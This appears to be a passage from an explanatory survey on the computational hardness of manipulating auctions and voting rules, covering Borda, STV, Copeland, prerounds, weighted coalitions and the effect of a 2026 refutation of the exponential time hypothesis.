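The program can't improve a perfect choice, so bidders with unlimited computation follow the advice automatically. The guarantee therefore still holds if bidders get better at the computation. Cai and colleagues show that their concept is essentially equivalent to algorithmic implementation. They apply theirs to an auction whose dominant strategy is too hard to find, while Babaioff and colleagues apply algorithmic implementation to an auction with no dominant strategy.

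### The gap between truthful and non-truthful auctions

When submodular bidders are honest, a fast algorithm guarantees $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible welfare. But no fast truthful mechanism can guarantee welfare within a factor of $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems. With a million items, $\sqrt m$ is 1,000, while $(\log\log m)^3$, the factor for advised strategies, is about 80 (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors), so relaxing truthfulness to advised strategies avoids most of this loss.

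The limit applies only if both the centre and the bidders have to compute quickly. Truthful auctions do much better if bidders can always pick their favourite bundle at posted prices. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) gives an auction that comes within a factor of about $\log\log m$ of the best allocation, which is about 4 for a million items. The previous best factor, from 2021, was the square of this. Both results cover XOS values, where several lists each give every item a value, and a bundle is worth its highest total on any one list. This class includes all submodular values. Both auctions use randomness, and without it the best known factor is about $\sqrt{m/\log m}$, or 224 for a million items. Cai and colleagues' proof is for an earlier auction, so extending it to the new one would take further work.

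Requiring truthfulness can also lower the welfare a mechanism can guarantee when communication is limited, even if computation is not. *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) considers two bidders with XOS values. A non-truthful procedure guarantees three quarters of the best possible welfare using a number of bits polynomial in $m$. Assadi and colleagues prove that a truthful mechanism without randomness needs exponentially many bits to guarantee more than 179/240, or about 74.6 per cent. This was the first proof of such a gap, though the gap is only 1/240.

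The proof builds on *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski 2018). In any truthful auction, each bidder in effect faces a price list for bundles, which depends only on the others' values, and gets the bundle that is best for them at those prices. Dobzinski shows that for XOS and several other classes of values, a truthful auction with little communication can have only a limited number of possible price lists. With two bidders, each can therefore identify the other's price list in a short message. So if a truthful auction with little communication achieves some guarantee, a procedure in which both bidders simultaneously send the centre one short message can achieve it too. Assadi and colleagues prove that no such procedure can guarantee more than 179/240. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) extends the gap beyond two bidders.

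None of these limits assumed the exponential time hypothesis, so they still hold after its refutation. The limits on computation assume that P ≠ NP or that fast randomized algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems, and the limits on communication don't assume that any problem is hard to compute. The refutation does remove support for an exponential lower bound on the running time of the exact VCG mechanism. That bound came from the hardness of finding the largest independent set in a graph, since choosing the best set of non-overlapping bids is at least as hard.

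## Voting rules designed to be hard to manipulate

An auction designer can usually fall back on a truthful mechanism, even if it performs less well. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem mostly rules out this option for elections, so choosing a manipulable voting rule rarely means giving up an acceptable truthful one.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, were the first to propose computational hardness as a protection against manipulation. They compare voting to cryptography, where encrypting a message should be easy but deciphering it without permission should be hard. Similarly, finding the winner of an election should be easy, but finding a false ballot that gets the voter a better result should be hard.

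Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give several reasons to want protection against manipulation. A candidate most people like may lose because everyone expects the others to treat the candidate as hopeless. Well-informed voters get more influence than the rest. Even if everyone manipulates equally well, they waste effort on it.

### The manipulation problem

Suppose one voter, the manipulator, knows the voting rule and everyone else's ballot, and wants a particular candidate to win. The manipulation problem is to decide whether the manipulator can cast a ballot that makes that candidate win.

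In Conitzer and Walsh's example, three people each vote for one candidate, and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. The first voter chooses A and the second chooses B. The third likes C best and A least. Voting for C produces a three-way tie, which A wins, so the third voter does better by voting for B, who then wins. A manipulator can find their best achievable result by checking, for each candidate in turn, whether any of their possible votes would make that candidate win.

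Bartholdi and colleagues assume that a manipulator knows every other ballot, though nobody in a real election does. They argue that someone who wants to protect an election should make the most cautious assumption. If manipulation is hard for a voter who knows everything, having less information doesn't make it easier in general.

If a voting rule's winner is easy to compute, a manipulator can easily check whether a proposed ballot works by counting the votes, so the manipulation problem is in NP. Finding a ballot that works may be much harder, since 20 candidates can be ranked in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways.

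### A greedy method that defeats many rules

For many common rules, the manipulator doesn't need to search through all these rankings. In Bartholdi and colleagues' greedy method, the manipulator ranks their preferred candidate, P, first, then fills each following place with any remaining candidate who can go there without stopping P from winning. If at some point there is no such candidate, no ranking the manipulator submits can make P win.

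Under the Borda rule with four candidates, a ballot gives 3 points to the first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. Suppose three other voters have given A 7 points, P 5, B 4 and C 2, and the manipulator's real ranking is P, A, B, C. An honest ballot gives A 9 points and P 8, so A wins. The greedy method starts by putting P first, which gives P 8 points. Putting A second would give it 9, so B goes second. Putting A third would produce a tie, so C goes third. A goes last on the ballot and stays at 7 points, so P wins.

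The method finds a winning ballot whenever one exists, provided that the highest score wins and that each candidate's score depends only on whom the manipulator ranks below them and never falls when candidates are added to that group. To see why, suppose the method gets stuck even though some ballot would elect P. Let D be the unplaced candidate whom the winning ballot ranks highest. That ballot ranks D above all the other unplaced candidates, and D still loses to P. If D takes the next place on the greedy ballot, only those other unplaced candidates are below D, so D's score is no higher than on the winning ballot. P's score is no lower, because P is at the top. The method could therefore have placed D next, so it wasn't stuck.

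With 20 candidates, the method needs at most 190 checks. It works for plurality, which counts only first choices; Borda; maximin, which scores candidates by their worst result against any single rival; and Copeland, which scores them by head-to-head wins minus losses. It also works for any weighted average of these rules' scores, so a designer can't block it by averaging them.

### Breaking ties by the strength of beaten opponents

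Candidates often tie on Copeland score. Second-order Copeland breaks these ties by summing the Copeland scores of the opponents each tied candidate has beaten, so beating a strong opponent counts for more. Chess federations use similar tie-breaks in tournaments.

The greedy method fails here because a candidate's score also depends on how the manipulator orders the candidates further down the ballot. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that the manipulation problem is NP-hard by building elections in which the right ballot solves a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause is true.

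For each variable, the election has two candidates, such as X and not-X, who are tied with each other. The manipulator's ballot can decide each tied pair either way, but it can't change the result of any other pair, because the margin there is two votes. Each clause also has a candidate, who beats the three candidates that appear in the clause. P and the clause candidates have equal Copeland scores, but P is 3 points ahead on the tie-break.

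A clause candidate gains a point for each of those three beaten opponents who wins their tied pair, so it catches up with P only if all three win. If we call a candidate "true" when they *lose* their tied pair, then P is the sole winner exactly when every clause contains at least one true literal. A fast method for finding the right ballot would therefore also be a fast method for solving such formulas, which is an NP-hard problem.

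This protection comes entirely from the tie-break. If some ballot gives P the highest Copeland score outright, the greedy method finds it.

Bartholdi and colleagues concede that their theorem covers only the worst case, and that real elections may be small or regular enough to manipulate easily. But they point out that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is also a worst-case result.

### Single transferable vote

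Under single transferable vote (STV) with one winner, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out in each round, and their votes go to the next remaining candidate on each ballot. This continues until only one candidate is left.

The order in which candidates drop out can matter more than a first-place vote. Suppose P has 10 first-place votes, Q has 7 and R has 7. Q's supporters rank P second, R's supporters rank Q second, and R drops out if Q and R tie. If a manipulator who wants P to win ranks P first, the count becomes 11, 7 and 7. R drops out, and Q beats P by 14 to 11. If the manipulator instead ranks R first and P second, Q drops out, and P beats R by 17 to 8. No ballot with P first would have worked, so the greedy method fails at its first step, when it ranks P first.

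John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating STV is NP-hard, even for a single voter who knows all the other ballots. The result is more relevant to real elections than the one for second-order Copeland, because countries and cities use STV and because, as Conitzer and Walsh note, the hardness doesn't depend on how the rule breaks ties. Researchers have since shown that manipulation is also NP-hard for other rules that remove candidates one at a time, such as Baldwin's, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

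However, manipulation is hard only when there are many candidates. *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, gives a method for finding a manipulation by following the count round by round. The manipulator has a choice only when their vote would save the candidate who is about to drop out. If they save that candidate, their vote is committed until the candidate drops out; otherwise, it remains free in the next round. The number of cases therefore grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.62 for each extra candidate.

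With 10 candidates, this factor is less than 123, compared with 3,628,800 possible ballots. With 40 candidates, it is about 229 million, which a computer can manage. Most counts involve far fewer cases, because one vote in a large electorate rarely saves a candidate from elimination.

### Adding a round of head-to-head contests

A designer can also make an existing rule harder to manipulate. In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, Conitzer and Sandholm do this by adding a preround. The centre pairs up the candidates and keeps the one in each pair whom more voters prefer, with a bye for one candidate if the number is odd. The original rule then chooses among the survivors, using the same ballots. Conitzer and Sandholm were partly concerned with elections among software agents, where an expert has to write a good manipulation program only once.

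The preround preserves some of the original rule's merits. Conitzer (2006) notes in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* that if the original rule always elects a candidate who beats every other one head-to-head when such a candidate exists, the new rule does too. But when there is no such candidate, the winner may depend on how candidates are paired in the preround, which gives influence to whoever sets the pairings.

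If the centre announces the schedule before the vote, manipulation becomes NP-hard for plurality, Borda and maximin, all of which are easy to manipulate without the preround. The proof again uses a logical formula, and it is easiest to follow for plurality. Take the formula "(x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z)". The candidates are P, the clause candidates C1 and C2, and two candidates for each variable. The 34 other voters have these first choices:

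| Votes | First choice |
|---|---|
| 10 | P |
| 8 | C1 |
| 8 | C2 |
| 4 | X, Y and not-Z in some order, followed by C1 |
| 4 | Not-X, Y and Z in some order, followed by C2 |

In the preround, X meets not-X, Y meets not-Y, and Z meets not-Z. The other voters are evenly split on all three pairs, so the manipulator's ballot decides which candidate in each pair survives. This time, the surviving candidate represents the literal that is true. P, C1 and C2 also survive, because they meet dummy candidates whom all the other voters rank last.

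If at least one of X, Y and not-Z survives, the first group of four votes stays with the survivors, and C1 has only 8 votes. If none survives, those four votes go to C1, who then beats P by 12 votes to 10. The same applies to C2. A surviving variable candidate never gets more than 8 votes from the other voters. The manipulator's own first-place vote cannot change the result, so P wins exactly when both clauses are true.

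In this example, a random guess elects P three quarters of the time, because six of the eight ways of breaking the three ties make the formula true. With 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ ways of breaking the ties, and the formula may be true for only one of them or for none.

The difficulty of manipulation depends on the number of tied pairs. For each way of breaking the ties, the manipulator knows who will survive and can use the greedy method on the survivors, placing each loser directly below the opponent who beat them. With three tied pairs, the manipulator runs the greedy method at most eight times. Ties are rare in large elections. If 1,000 other voters each choose at random between the two candidates in a pair, the chance of an exact tie is about 2.5 per cent. An election with ten such pairs would have at least one tie only about a quarter of the time.

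Conitzer and Walsh describe several other combinations that often make manipulation harder, such as a runoff between the winners of two different rules. The centre can also leave voters uncertain about which of several rules it will use.

### Drawing the schedule later

Conitzer and Sandholm show that the problem becomes harder still if the manipulator doesn't know the schedule in advance:

| When the centre draws the schedule | Difficulty | What the manipulator has to work out |
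|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | NP-hard | A ballot that elects P |
| After the vote, at random | #P-hard | Whether a ballot can give P at least a certain chance |
| In stages during the vote | PSPACE-hard | A plan for answering questions as the draw unfolds |

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many solutions a problem in NP has. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any, and it can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, it is easy to find a way to give ten workers one job each from the jobs they can do, if there is one, but no fast method is known for counting all the ways when the numbers are large.

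The proof for a random draw turns this counting problem into an election. Suppose there are 21 candidates: P, ten blockers and ten challengers. P wins only if the preround removes all the blockers. Every blocker would beat P, so P needs the bye, and each blocker has to meet a challenger who beats that blocker. To work out P's chance of winning, the manipulator has to count the schedules in which this happens.

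This #P-hardness result gives weaker protection against manipulation than one might expect. In these elections, the manipulator's ballot can't change P's chance of winning, so the manipulator loses nothing by skipping the calculation. That chance is at most about one in 3,800, because at most 3,628,800 of the 13,749,310,575 possible schedules are favourable. In other elections, a manipulator can compare a few promising ballots by drawing random schedules on a computer. Ten thousand draws usually estimate a candidate's chance to within one percentage point.

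PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try the possible solutions one after another and reuse the same memory. It also includes many problems of planning when outcomes depend on chance.

In the interleaved version, the centre alternates between drawing part of the schedule and asking all voters about one pair. In the proof, chance and the manipulator take turns setting the variables of a formula, starting with chance. The best answer to each question depends on all the possible outcomes of the remaining draws. The centre asks everyone the same questions, and earlier answers don't affect later questions, so voters can't use the questions to infer how others voted. A voter could still simulate the rest of the election after each possible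 answer and choose the answer that does better, but this isn't guaranteed to find the best plan.

### Few candidates and weighted votes

All these results depend on having a large number of candidates. With five candidates there are only 120 possible ballots, so a manipulator who knows the other votes can try them all. A coalition whose members' votes count equally also has fairly few options, because only the number of members who cast each ballot matters. Ten members ranking three candidates have 3,003 combinations to try.

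With many candidates, coordinating a manipulation can be hard even for two voters. Conitzer and Walsh report that one voter can manipulate the Borda rule with the greedy method, but that the problem is NP-hard for two. They also describe a fast method by Zuckerman and colleagues that needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum.

For elections with few candidates, Conitzer and colleagues consider weighted votes, such as those of shareholders or party groups in a parliament. The veto rule illustrates why manipulation is hard in this setting. Each voter vetoes one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose a coalition wants A to win against B and C, and others have already cast 13 vetoes against A. The coalition must then cast at least 14 vetoes against each of B and C.

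Four shareholders with 4, 6, 8 and 10 votes can split their votes evenly, because 4 + 10 and 6 + 8 are both 14. Four shareholders with 2, 6, 10 and 10 votes have the same total but can't split it evenly, so candidate A loses. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, and so is manipulating the veto rule with weighted votes.

The next table gives the number of candidates at which weighted coalitional manipulation becomes NP-hard. "Never" means a fast method exists for any number of candidates.

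| Rule | Making a candidate win | Making a candidate lose |
|---|---|---|
| STV, plurality with runoff | 3 | 3 |
| Borda, veto | 3 | Never |
| Copeland, maximin | 4 | Never |
| Plurality, knockout cup with a known draw | Never | Never |

Stopping a candidate is often easier than electing one. Under the score-based rules, the coalition can check, for each rival, whether the unwanted candidate loses when every member ranks that rival first and the unwanted candidate last. If the unwanted candidate wins in every case, no other votes by the coalition can change that.

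In a knockout cup, the winner of each head-to-head contest advances to the next round. If the centre draws the pairings at random after the vote, making a candidate win with more than a given probability becomes NP-hard with seven or more candidates. Small details of a voting rule can also affect how hard it is to manipulate. Conitzer and Walsh report that with three candidates and weighted votes, making someone the sole Copeland winner is NP-hard if a head-to-head tie earns no points, but easy if it earns any other score.

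The veto rule is computationally hard to manipulate only when the weights are very large. A computer can go through the shareholders one by one and keep a list of all the totals that some subset of them can reach. If the weights add up to a million, this list has at most about a million entries. A coalition can also try starting with its largest member and always adding the next largest to the side that has fewer votes so far. This finds the even split of 4, 6, 8 and 10, but it fails for 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, where one side needs both of the 3s.

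Conitzer and colleagues extend the hardness results for coalitions to a single voter who is unsure how the others will vote. They replace each member of the coalition with a voter who chooses a ballot at random. The favoured candidate then has some chance of winning exactly when the coalition could have made that candidate win, so even deciding whether that chance is above zero is NP-hard. This holds with only three candidates under Borda, veto and STV. It also holds when votes have equal weight, if some blocs of voters always vote alike.

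A single voter with three candidates has only six possible ballots, so the hard part is judging the odds of each outcome. Conitzer and colleagues consider the objection that a voter might be able to pick the best ballot without knowing these odds. They reply that a voter who can either secure an acceptable candidate or gamble on a favourite needs to know whether the favourite's chance is high enough. But this voter can estimate the chance by simulating the election many times. If the estimate is too rough to decide between the two options, they are almost equally good, and the voter loses very little by picking the wrong one.

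## How often manipulation is easy in practice

If a voting rule is NP-hard to manipulate and P ≠ NP, every fast method of manipulating it fails in some elections, but it might fail so rarely that a manipulator would never notice. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, point out that no rule can be hard to manipulate in every election, because a manipulator could keep a small database of elections with solutions already worked out. A designer can hope at best for a rule that is hard to manipulate in, say, 99 per cent of elections.

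Complexity theory limits how rarely a fast method can fail, but the limit is loose. *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2011) explains that if a fast method for an NP-hard problem were wrong on only about $n^{\log n}$ inputs of length $n$, there would be a nearly fast method for every problem in NP, which few researchers believe. There are $2^n$ inputs of length $n$, so a method can make far more mistakes than this and still almost always be right. For example, the theorem doesn't rule out a method that is wrong on $2^{n/2}$ inputs, which is about one in $10^{150}$ for inputs of 1,000 bits.

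### When only two candidates can win

Several researchers had tried to design a rule that is usually hard to manipulate, and all had failed. Conitzer and Sandholm's explanation is that when a few manipulators can change the result at all, they can usually choose between only two winners. A simple method then finds ballots that elect each of them:

1. Choose any ballots for the manipulators and see who wins. Call the winner W.
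2. For each other candidate X in turn, have every manipulator rank X first and W last. Stop as soon as someone other than W wins.

With 20 candidates, this requires counting the votes at most 20 times. The method works for any rule whose winner is quick to compute, because it uses the rule only to count votes.

In the earlier Borda example, the other voters have given A 7 points, P 5, B 4 and C 2. Suppose A wins ties. The manipulator's honest ballot elects A. If the manipulator ranks B or C first and A last, nobody gets more than A's 7 points, so A still wins. If the manipulator ranks P first and A last, P wins by 8 points to 7. These four counts show that P is the only other candidate the manipulator can elect, so the manipulator doesn't need to try all 24 ballots.

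The method always succeeds if exactly two candidates can win and the election is weakly monotone. Weak monotonicity means that if X can win at all, W does not win when every manipulator ranks X first and W last. Suppose only W and X can win. If the method reaches X, it has every manipulator rank X first and W last, so W loses and X must win. If it stops earlier, it has found a winner other than W, who must be X.

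If a share $p$ of manipulable elections meets both conditions, the method succeeds in at least that share of them. So if most manipulable elections meet both conditions, no rule can be hard to manipulate in most of them.

The method can also succeed when an election isn't weakly monotone. In the single transferable vote (STV) example with 10, 7 and 7 first-place votes for P, Q and R, ranking P first and Q last still elects Q. But the method also tries ranking R first and Q last, which eliminates Q and elects P.

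When three candidates can win, the problem can become NP-hard again. In the veto example with shareholders, the coalition can elect B if all its members veto C, or elect C if they all veto B. To elect A, they must split their vetoes evenly between B and C, which the method never tests.

### How common such elections are

Conitzer and Sandholm argue that a sensible rule should be weakly monotone in most elections, because ranking a candidate higher should generally help that candidate. Without this requirement, one can easily design a rule that is always hard to manipulate. For example, the centre could count a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem. But such a ballot would no longer simply express support for some candidates over others.

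They also expect three-way contests to be rare, because candidates' scores tend to move apart as the number of voters grows. A rough calculation supports this even when votes are random. With $n$ voters, the chance that the two leading candidates are within a vote of each other shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and the chance that the top three are this close shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. So roughly $1/\sqrt n$ of the elections that one voter can change are three-way contests, or about 1 per cent with 10,000 voters, ignoring constant factors.

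To test this, Conitzer and Sandholm generated votes with a model that dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 and assumes a correct ranking of the candidates. Each voter judges every pair of candidates correctly with a fixed probability, and starts again if the judgements form a cycle. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 manipulable elections and estimated how many met both conditions under eight common rules.

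With three candidates, one manipulator and a 60 per cent chance that a voter judges each pair correctly, the share approached 100 per cent for every rule as the number of voters grew. With random votes, the share exceeded 70 per cent for every rule in large elections. Five manipulators lowered the share in small elections, where a coalition that size can often elect any candidate. With five candidates and one manipulator, the share approached 100 per cent for every rule except STV, for which Conitzer and Sandholm had only a conservative lower bound.

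These experiments tested elections with at most five candidates, but the hardness results for single voters need many. With many candidates, the case for two-way contests therefore depends on the argument about scores.

A designer can escape the result by giving up one of its assumptions, but the alternatives that Conitzer and Sandholm consider have serious drawbacks:

- **Letting weak candidates win sometimes.** The centre could pick two candidates at random and elect the one whom more voters prefer. This is strategy-proof, but with ten candidates, someone who beats every rival head-to-head wins only 20 per cent of the time.
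- **Removing voters' stake in the result.** The centre could banish everyone whose ballot could have changed the winner to another country, where the result no longer affects them. This is also strategy-proof, but it may require banishing more than half the voters.
- **Using a rule whose winner is hard to compute.** The centre still needs a program that finds the winner reasonably quickly in practice, and manipulators could use the same program.

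### Junta distributions

Whether typical elections are easy to manipulate depends on which elections count as typical. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein tried to avoid this problem in 2006 by defining junta distributions, which are supposed to concentrate on elections that are hard to manipulate. One would expect a method that rarely fails on these to do at least as well on ordinary elections. They proved that a greedy method rarely fails on such a distribution when a coalition with weighted votes manipulates a scoring rule, such as Borda or veto, with a fixed number of candidates. In this method, the coalition's members vote one after another, and each ranks the favoured candidate first and the strongest rivals last.

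Conitzer and Sandholm object that the result covers only one class of rules, a constant number of candidates and one distribution. Gábor Erdélyi and colleagues later showed that the core conditions in the definition of a junta distribution are too weak to guarantee hard inputs, because many other NP-hard problems, including satisfiability, also become easy on some distribution that meets these conditions. Success on a junta distribution therefore doesn't by itself show that a method would succeed on ordinary elections.

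### Random changes to a ballot

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost every voting rule can be manipulated in at least one election, but that election might be extremely unusual. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) therefore studies how often a voter gets a better result by changing their ballot at random. In its model, each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the others.

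How often a voting rule can be manipulated must depend on how close it is to a rule that nobody can manipulate. For example, a rule that follows one voter's ballot in all but a few elections is only rarely manipulable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest share of elections in which the winner would have to change to make the rule non-manipulable, such as a dictatorship. (The exact definition differs slightly between papers.) Friedgut and colleagues proved a lower bound, in terms of $\varepsilon$, on how often manipulation is possible with three candidates. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended it to four or more candidates under neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the neutrality requirement.

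The table gives the minimum probability that a random change by a random voter succeeds, with $n$ voters and $m$ candidates. $C$ and $C'$ are constants.

| Result | Candidates | Rules | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | Any | $C\varepsilon^6/n$ |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | Neutral | $C'\varepsilon^2/n$ |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | Neutral | $\varepsilon^2/(10^9 n^4 m^{34})$ |
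| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | Any | $\varepsilon^{15}/(10^{41} n^{68} m^{167})$ |

All of these are inverse polynomials, so they shrink much more slowly than an exponential function as $n$ and $m$ grow. With three candidates, a voter can easily try all six ballots, so the results for that case have no bearing on computational hardness. The later results are relevant to it because they hold for any number of candidates and need only a small change to the honest ballot, in which the voter picks four adjacent candidates and reorders them at random. With 20 candidates there are 17 such groups, each with 23 new orders, so a voter who knows the other ballots can check every such change by counting the votes at most 391 times.

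In their geometric proof, Isaksson and colleagues represent each possible set of ballots as a point and connect two points if they differ in only one voter's ballot. The voting rule divides the points into regions, one for each winner, and every manipulation crosses a border between two regions. They prove that a large share of points lies where at least three regions meet, and then find manipulations near these points.

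Removing the neutrality assumption matters because most real rules treat all voters alike, and such rules cannot always treat all candidates alike. Suppose two voters rank candidates a and b in opposite orders, and the rule elects a. If the voters swap ballots, a rule that treats them alike must still elect a. But swapping the ballots has the same effect as swapping the candidates' names, so a neutral rule would have to elect b.

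The guaranteed probabilities are tiny. With 100 voters, five candidates and $\varepsilon = ½$, Isaksson and colleagues' theorem guarantees that at least one election in about $10^{32}$ is manipulable, while the lower bound from Mossel and Rácz's theorem is less than one in $10^{293}$. Mossel and Rácz acknowledge that their bounds are not tight and that they only sought to show that a polynomial bound exists. The true probabilities are probably much higher, but they fall as elections grow. Under plurality, the share of elections that any given voter can manipulate is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt n$.

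The theorems also allow for a voting rule that is hard to manipulate in most elections where manipulation is possible. They concern the share of all elections that are easy to manipulate, whereas a designer may care more about the share of manipulable elections that are easy. If one election in a hundred is manipulable and one in a billion is easy to manipulate, the theorems could still hold even though manipulation is hard in nearly all the manipulable elections. Friedgut and colleagues add that perhaps only a few voters can find a manipulation efficiently.

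They also concede that real votes are far from uniformly random. No theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution, because for any rule there is a distribution made up only of elections nobody can manipulate.

### Tests of manipulation algorithms

Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* that manipulating the Borda rule is NP-hard for a coalition of two. They then adapted methods for packing items into bins and for sharing jobs among processors to look for the smallest coalition that could elect a given candidate. In almost all the random elections they tested, these methods found an optimal manipulation. They concluded that NP-hardness may provide only weak protection against manipulation in practice.

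Exact methods are also feasible for small coalitions. *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems* (2013) gives an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as $t^{2m}$ for $m$ candidates and $t$ manipulators with equal votes. For two manipulators and ten candidates, that is about a million steps (ignoring smaller factors), compared with 13 trillion possible pairs of ballots.

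Toby Walsh, one of Davies's co-authors, ran similar tests on STV in 2010, using both random votes and votes from real elections. In almost every election, a computer could easily find a manipulation for a single voter or prove that there was none.

One reason is that a single vote rarely saves a candidate from elimination. If 1,000 other voters rank three candidates at random, one more vote can save a candidate in the first round in only about 5 per cent of elections.

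### Neural networks with limited information

All these methods assume that the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) instead trained neural networks to manipulate using the kind of information a voter might get from a poll. They trained more than 100,000 networks, in 26 sizes, on eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. They chose small elections because a single vote almost never decides a large one.

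Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the electorate. The most detailed was the margin between each pair of candidates. Other networks received only the order of these margins by size, or only which candidate in each pair had a majority. The rest received the number of first-place votes for each candidate, the order of the candidates by first-place votes, or the candidate who would win if everyone voted honestly. The network then chose a ballot. Holliday and colleagues measured the average gain over an honest ballot, as a fraction of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot and always picks the best reply.

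Borda was easy to manipulate. A manipulator who knew only the majority winner of each pair of candidates could still gain substantially, and the neural networks that learned to manipulate Borda could be smaller than those needed for some other methods. Instant runoff, another name for STV with one winner, was quite resistant when information was limited, although an ideal manipulator could exploit it more than some other methods.

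Minimax (also called the maximin rule) and Split Cycle resisted manipulation best overall. Both elect any candidate who beats every rival head-to-head. When there is a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Split Cycle ignores the narrowest victory in it. It then elects whoever is unbeaten. Networks given only the winner under honest voting gained little or nothing against these two methods, but under instant runoff they achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain.

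The results also depended on how the researchers generated voters' preferences. When each voter's utilities were independent and random, large enough networks could profitably manipulate all eight methods if given the majority winner between each pair of candidates. When voters and candidates had positions in a two-dimensional space and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson (which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores).

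Nanson is NP-hard to manipulate when there are many candidates, but networks learned to profit from manipulating it in the other models. This is weak evidence about computational hardness, because with at most six candidates there are only 720 possible ballots. These networks mainly lacked information. The ideal manipulator's lead over the best networks grew as the number of candidates rose from three to six, but the approach is infeasible beyond six because the network needs a separate output for every possible ballot.

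Instead of using a trained network, a manipulator could simulate many elections that fit the poll and choose the ballot that does best on average. Holliday and colleagues note that this is practical if the poll gives only the order of the candidates by first-place votes. If it gives exact margins, the manipulator may have to generate a huge number of elections to find enough that match. Resistance to these networks therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to a manipulator with more computing power. All the tests also had only one manipulator, so the results don't show what happens when everyone votes strategically.

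### After the exponential time hypothesis

NP-hardness does not show how quickly the difficulty of manipulation grows with the number of candidates, $m$. If the best method takes $2^m$ steps, manipulating an election with 100 candidates takes about $10^{30}$ steps. If it takes $2^{\sqrt m}$ steps, manipulating the same election takes about 1,000, yet both functions eventually outgrow every polynomial. Researchers used the exponential time hypothesis to argue that the difficulty of some problems grows like $2^m$.

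The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables took at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Bill Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that this made another problem exponential only if formulas could be translated into it without growing by more than a constant factor. Conitzer and Sandholm's proof for elections with a preround meets this condition because it uses only a few candidates for each variable and clause, and a standard result lets one assume that the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. Under the hypothesis, manipulating some of these elections would therefore have taken exponential time in the number of candidates.

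OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in about

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. It works for any fixed clause length, so it also refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a stricter version that concerns longer clauses. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted the original hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm without human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both companies produced proofs that a computer can check.

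The NP-hardness results for voting still hold, but the exponential lower bound for elections with a preround and some published bounds on election control lose their support. Election control means influencing the result by changing who votes or who runs. *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (2023) used the two hypotheses to suggest that brute force is essentially the best method for several control problems. These bounds could still be true, because refuting a hypothesis does not refute everything that followed from it, as Lance Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity.

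The refutation also doesn't automatically provide a faster way to manipulate. Weighted coalitions under the veto rule have to solve a version of Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm doesn't speed up Subset Sum, whose best methods still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$ numbers. That running time was never much protection against manipulation by small coalitions, since 40 shareholders would need only about a million steps.

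For STV, translating the problem directly into a Boolean formula doesn't help either. Describing a ranking of $m$ candidates takes about $m\log_2 m$ yes-or-no variables, even before describing the count. The exponent in the running-time bound then grows faster than $m$, so the existing search, which takes about $1.62^m$ steps, has the better guarantee when there are many candidates.

Both new algorithms can also count a formula's solutions, so researchers can no longer assume that counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas takes exponential time. Manipulating the voting rule that draws the preround schedule after the vote is still #P-hard, but researchers can no longer use that assumption to argue that it takes exponential time.

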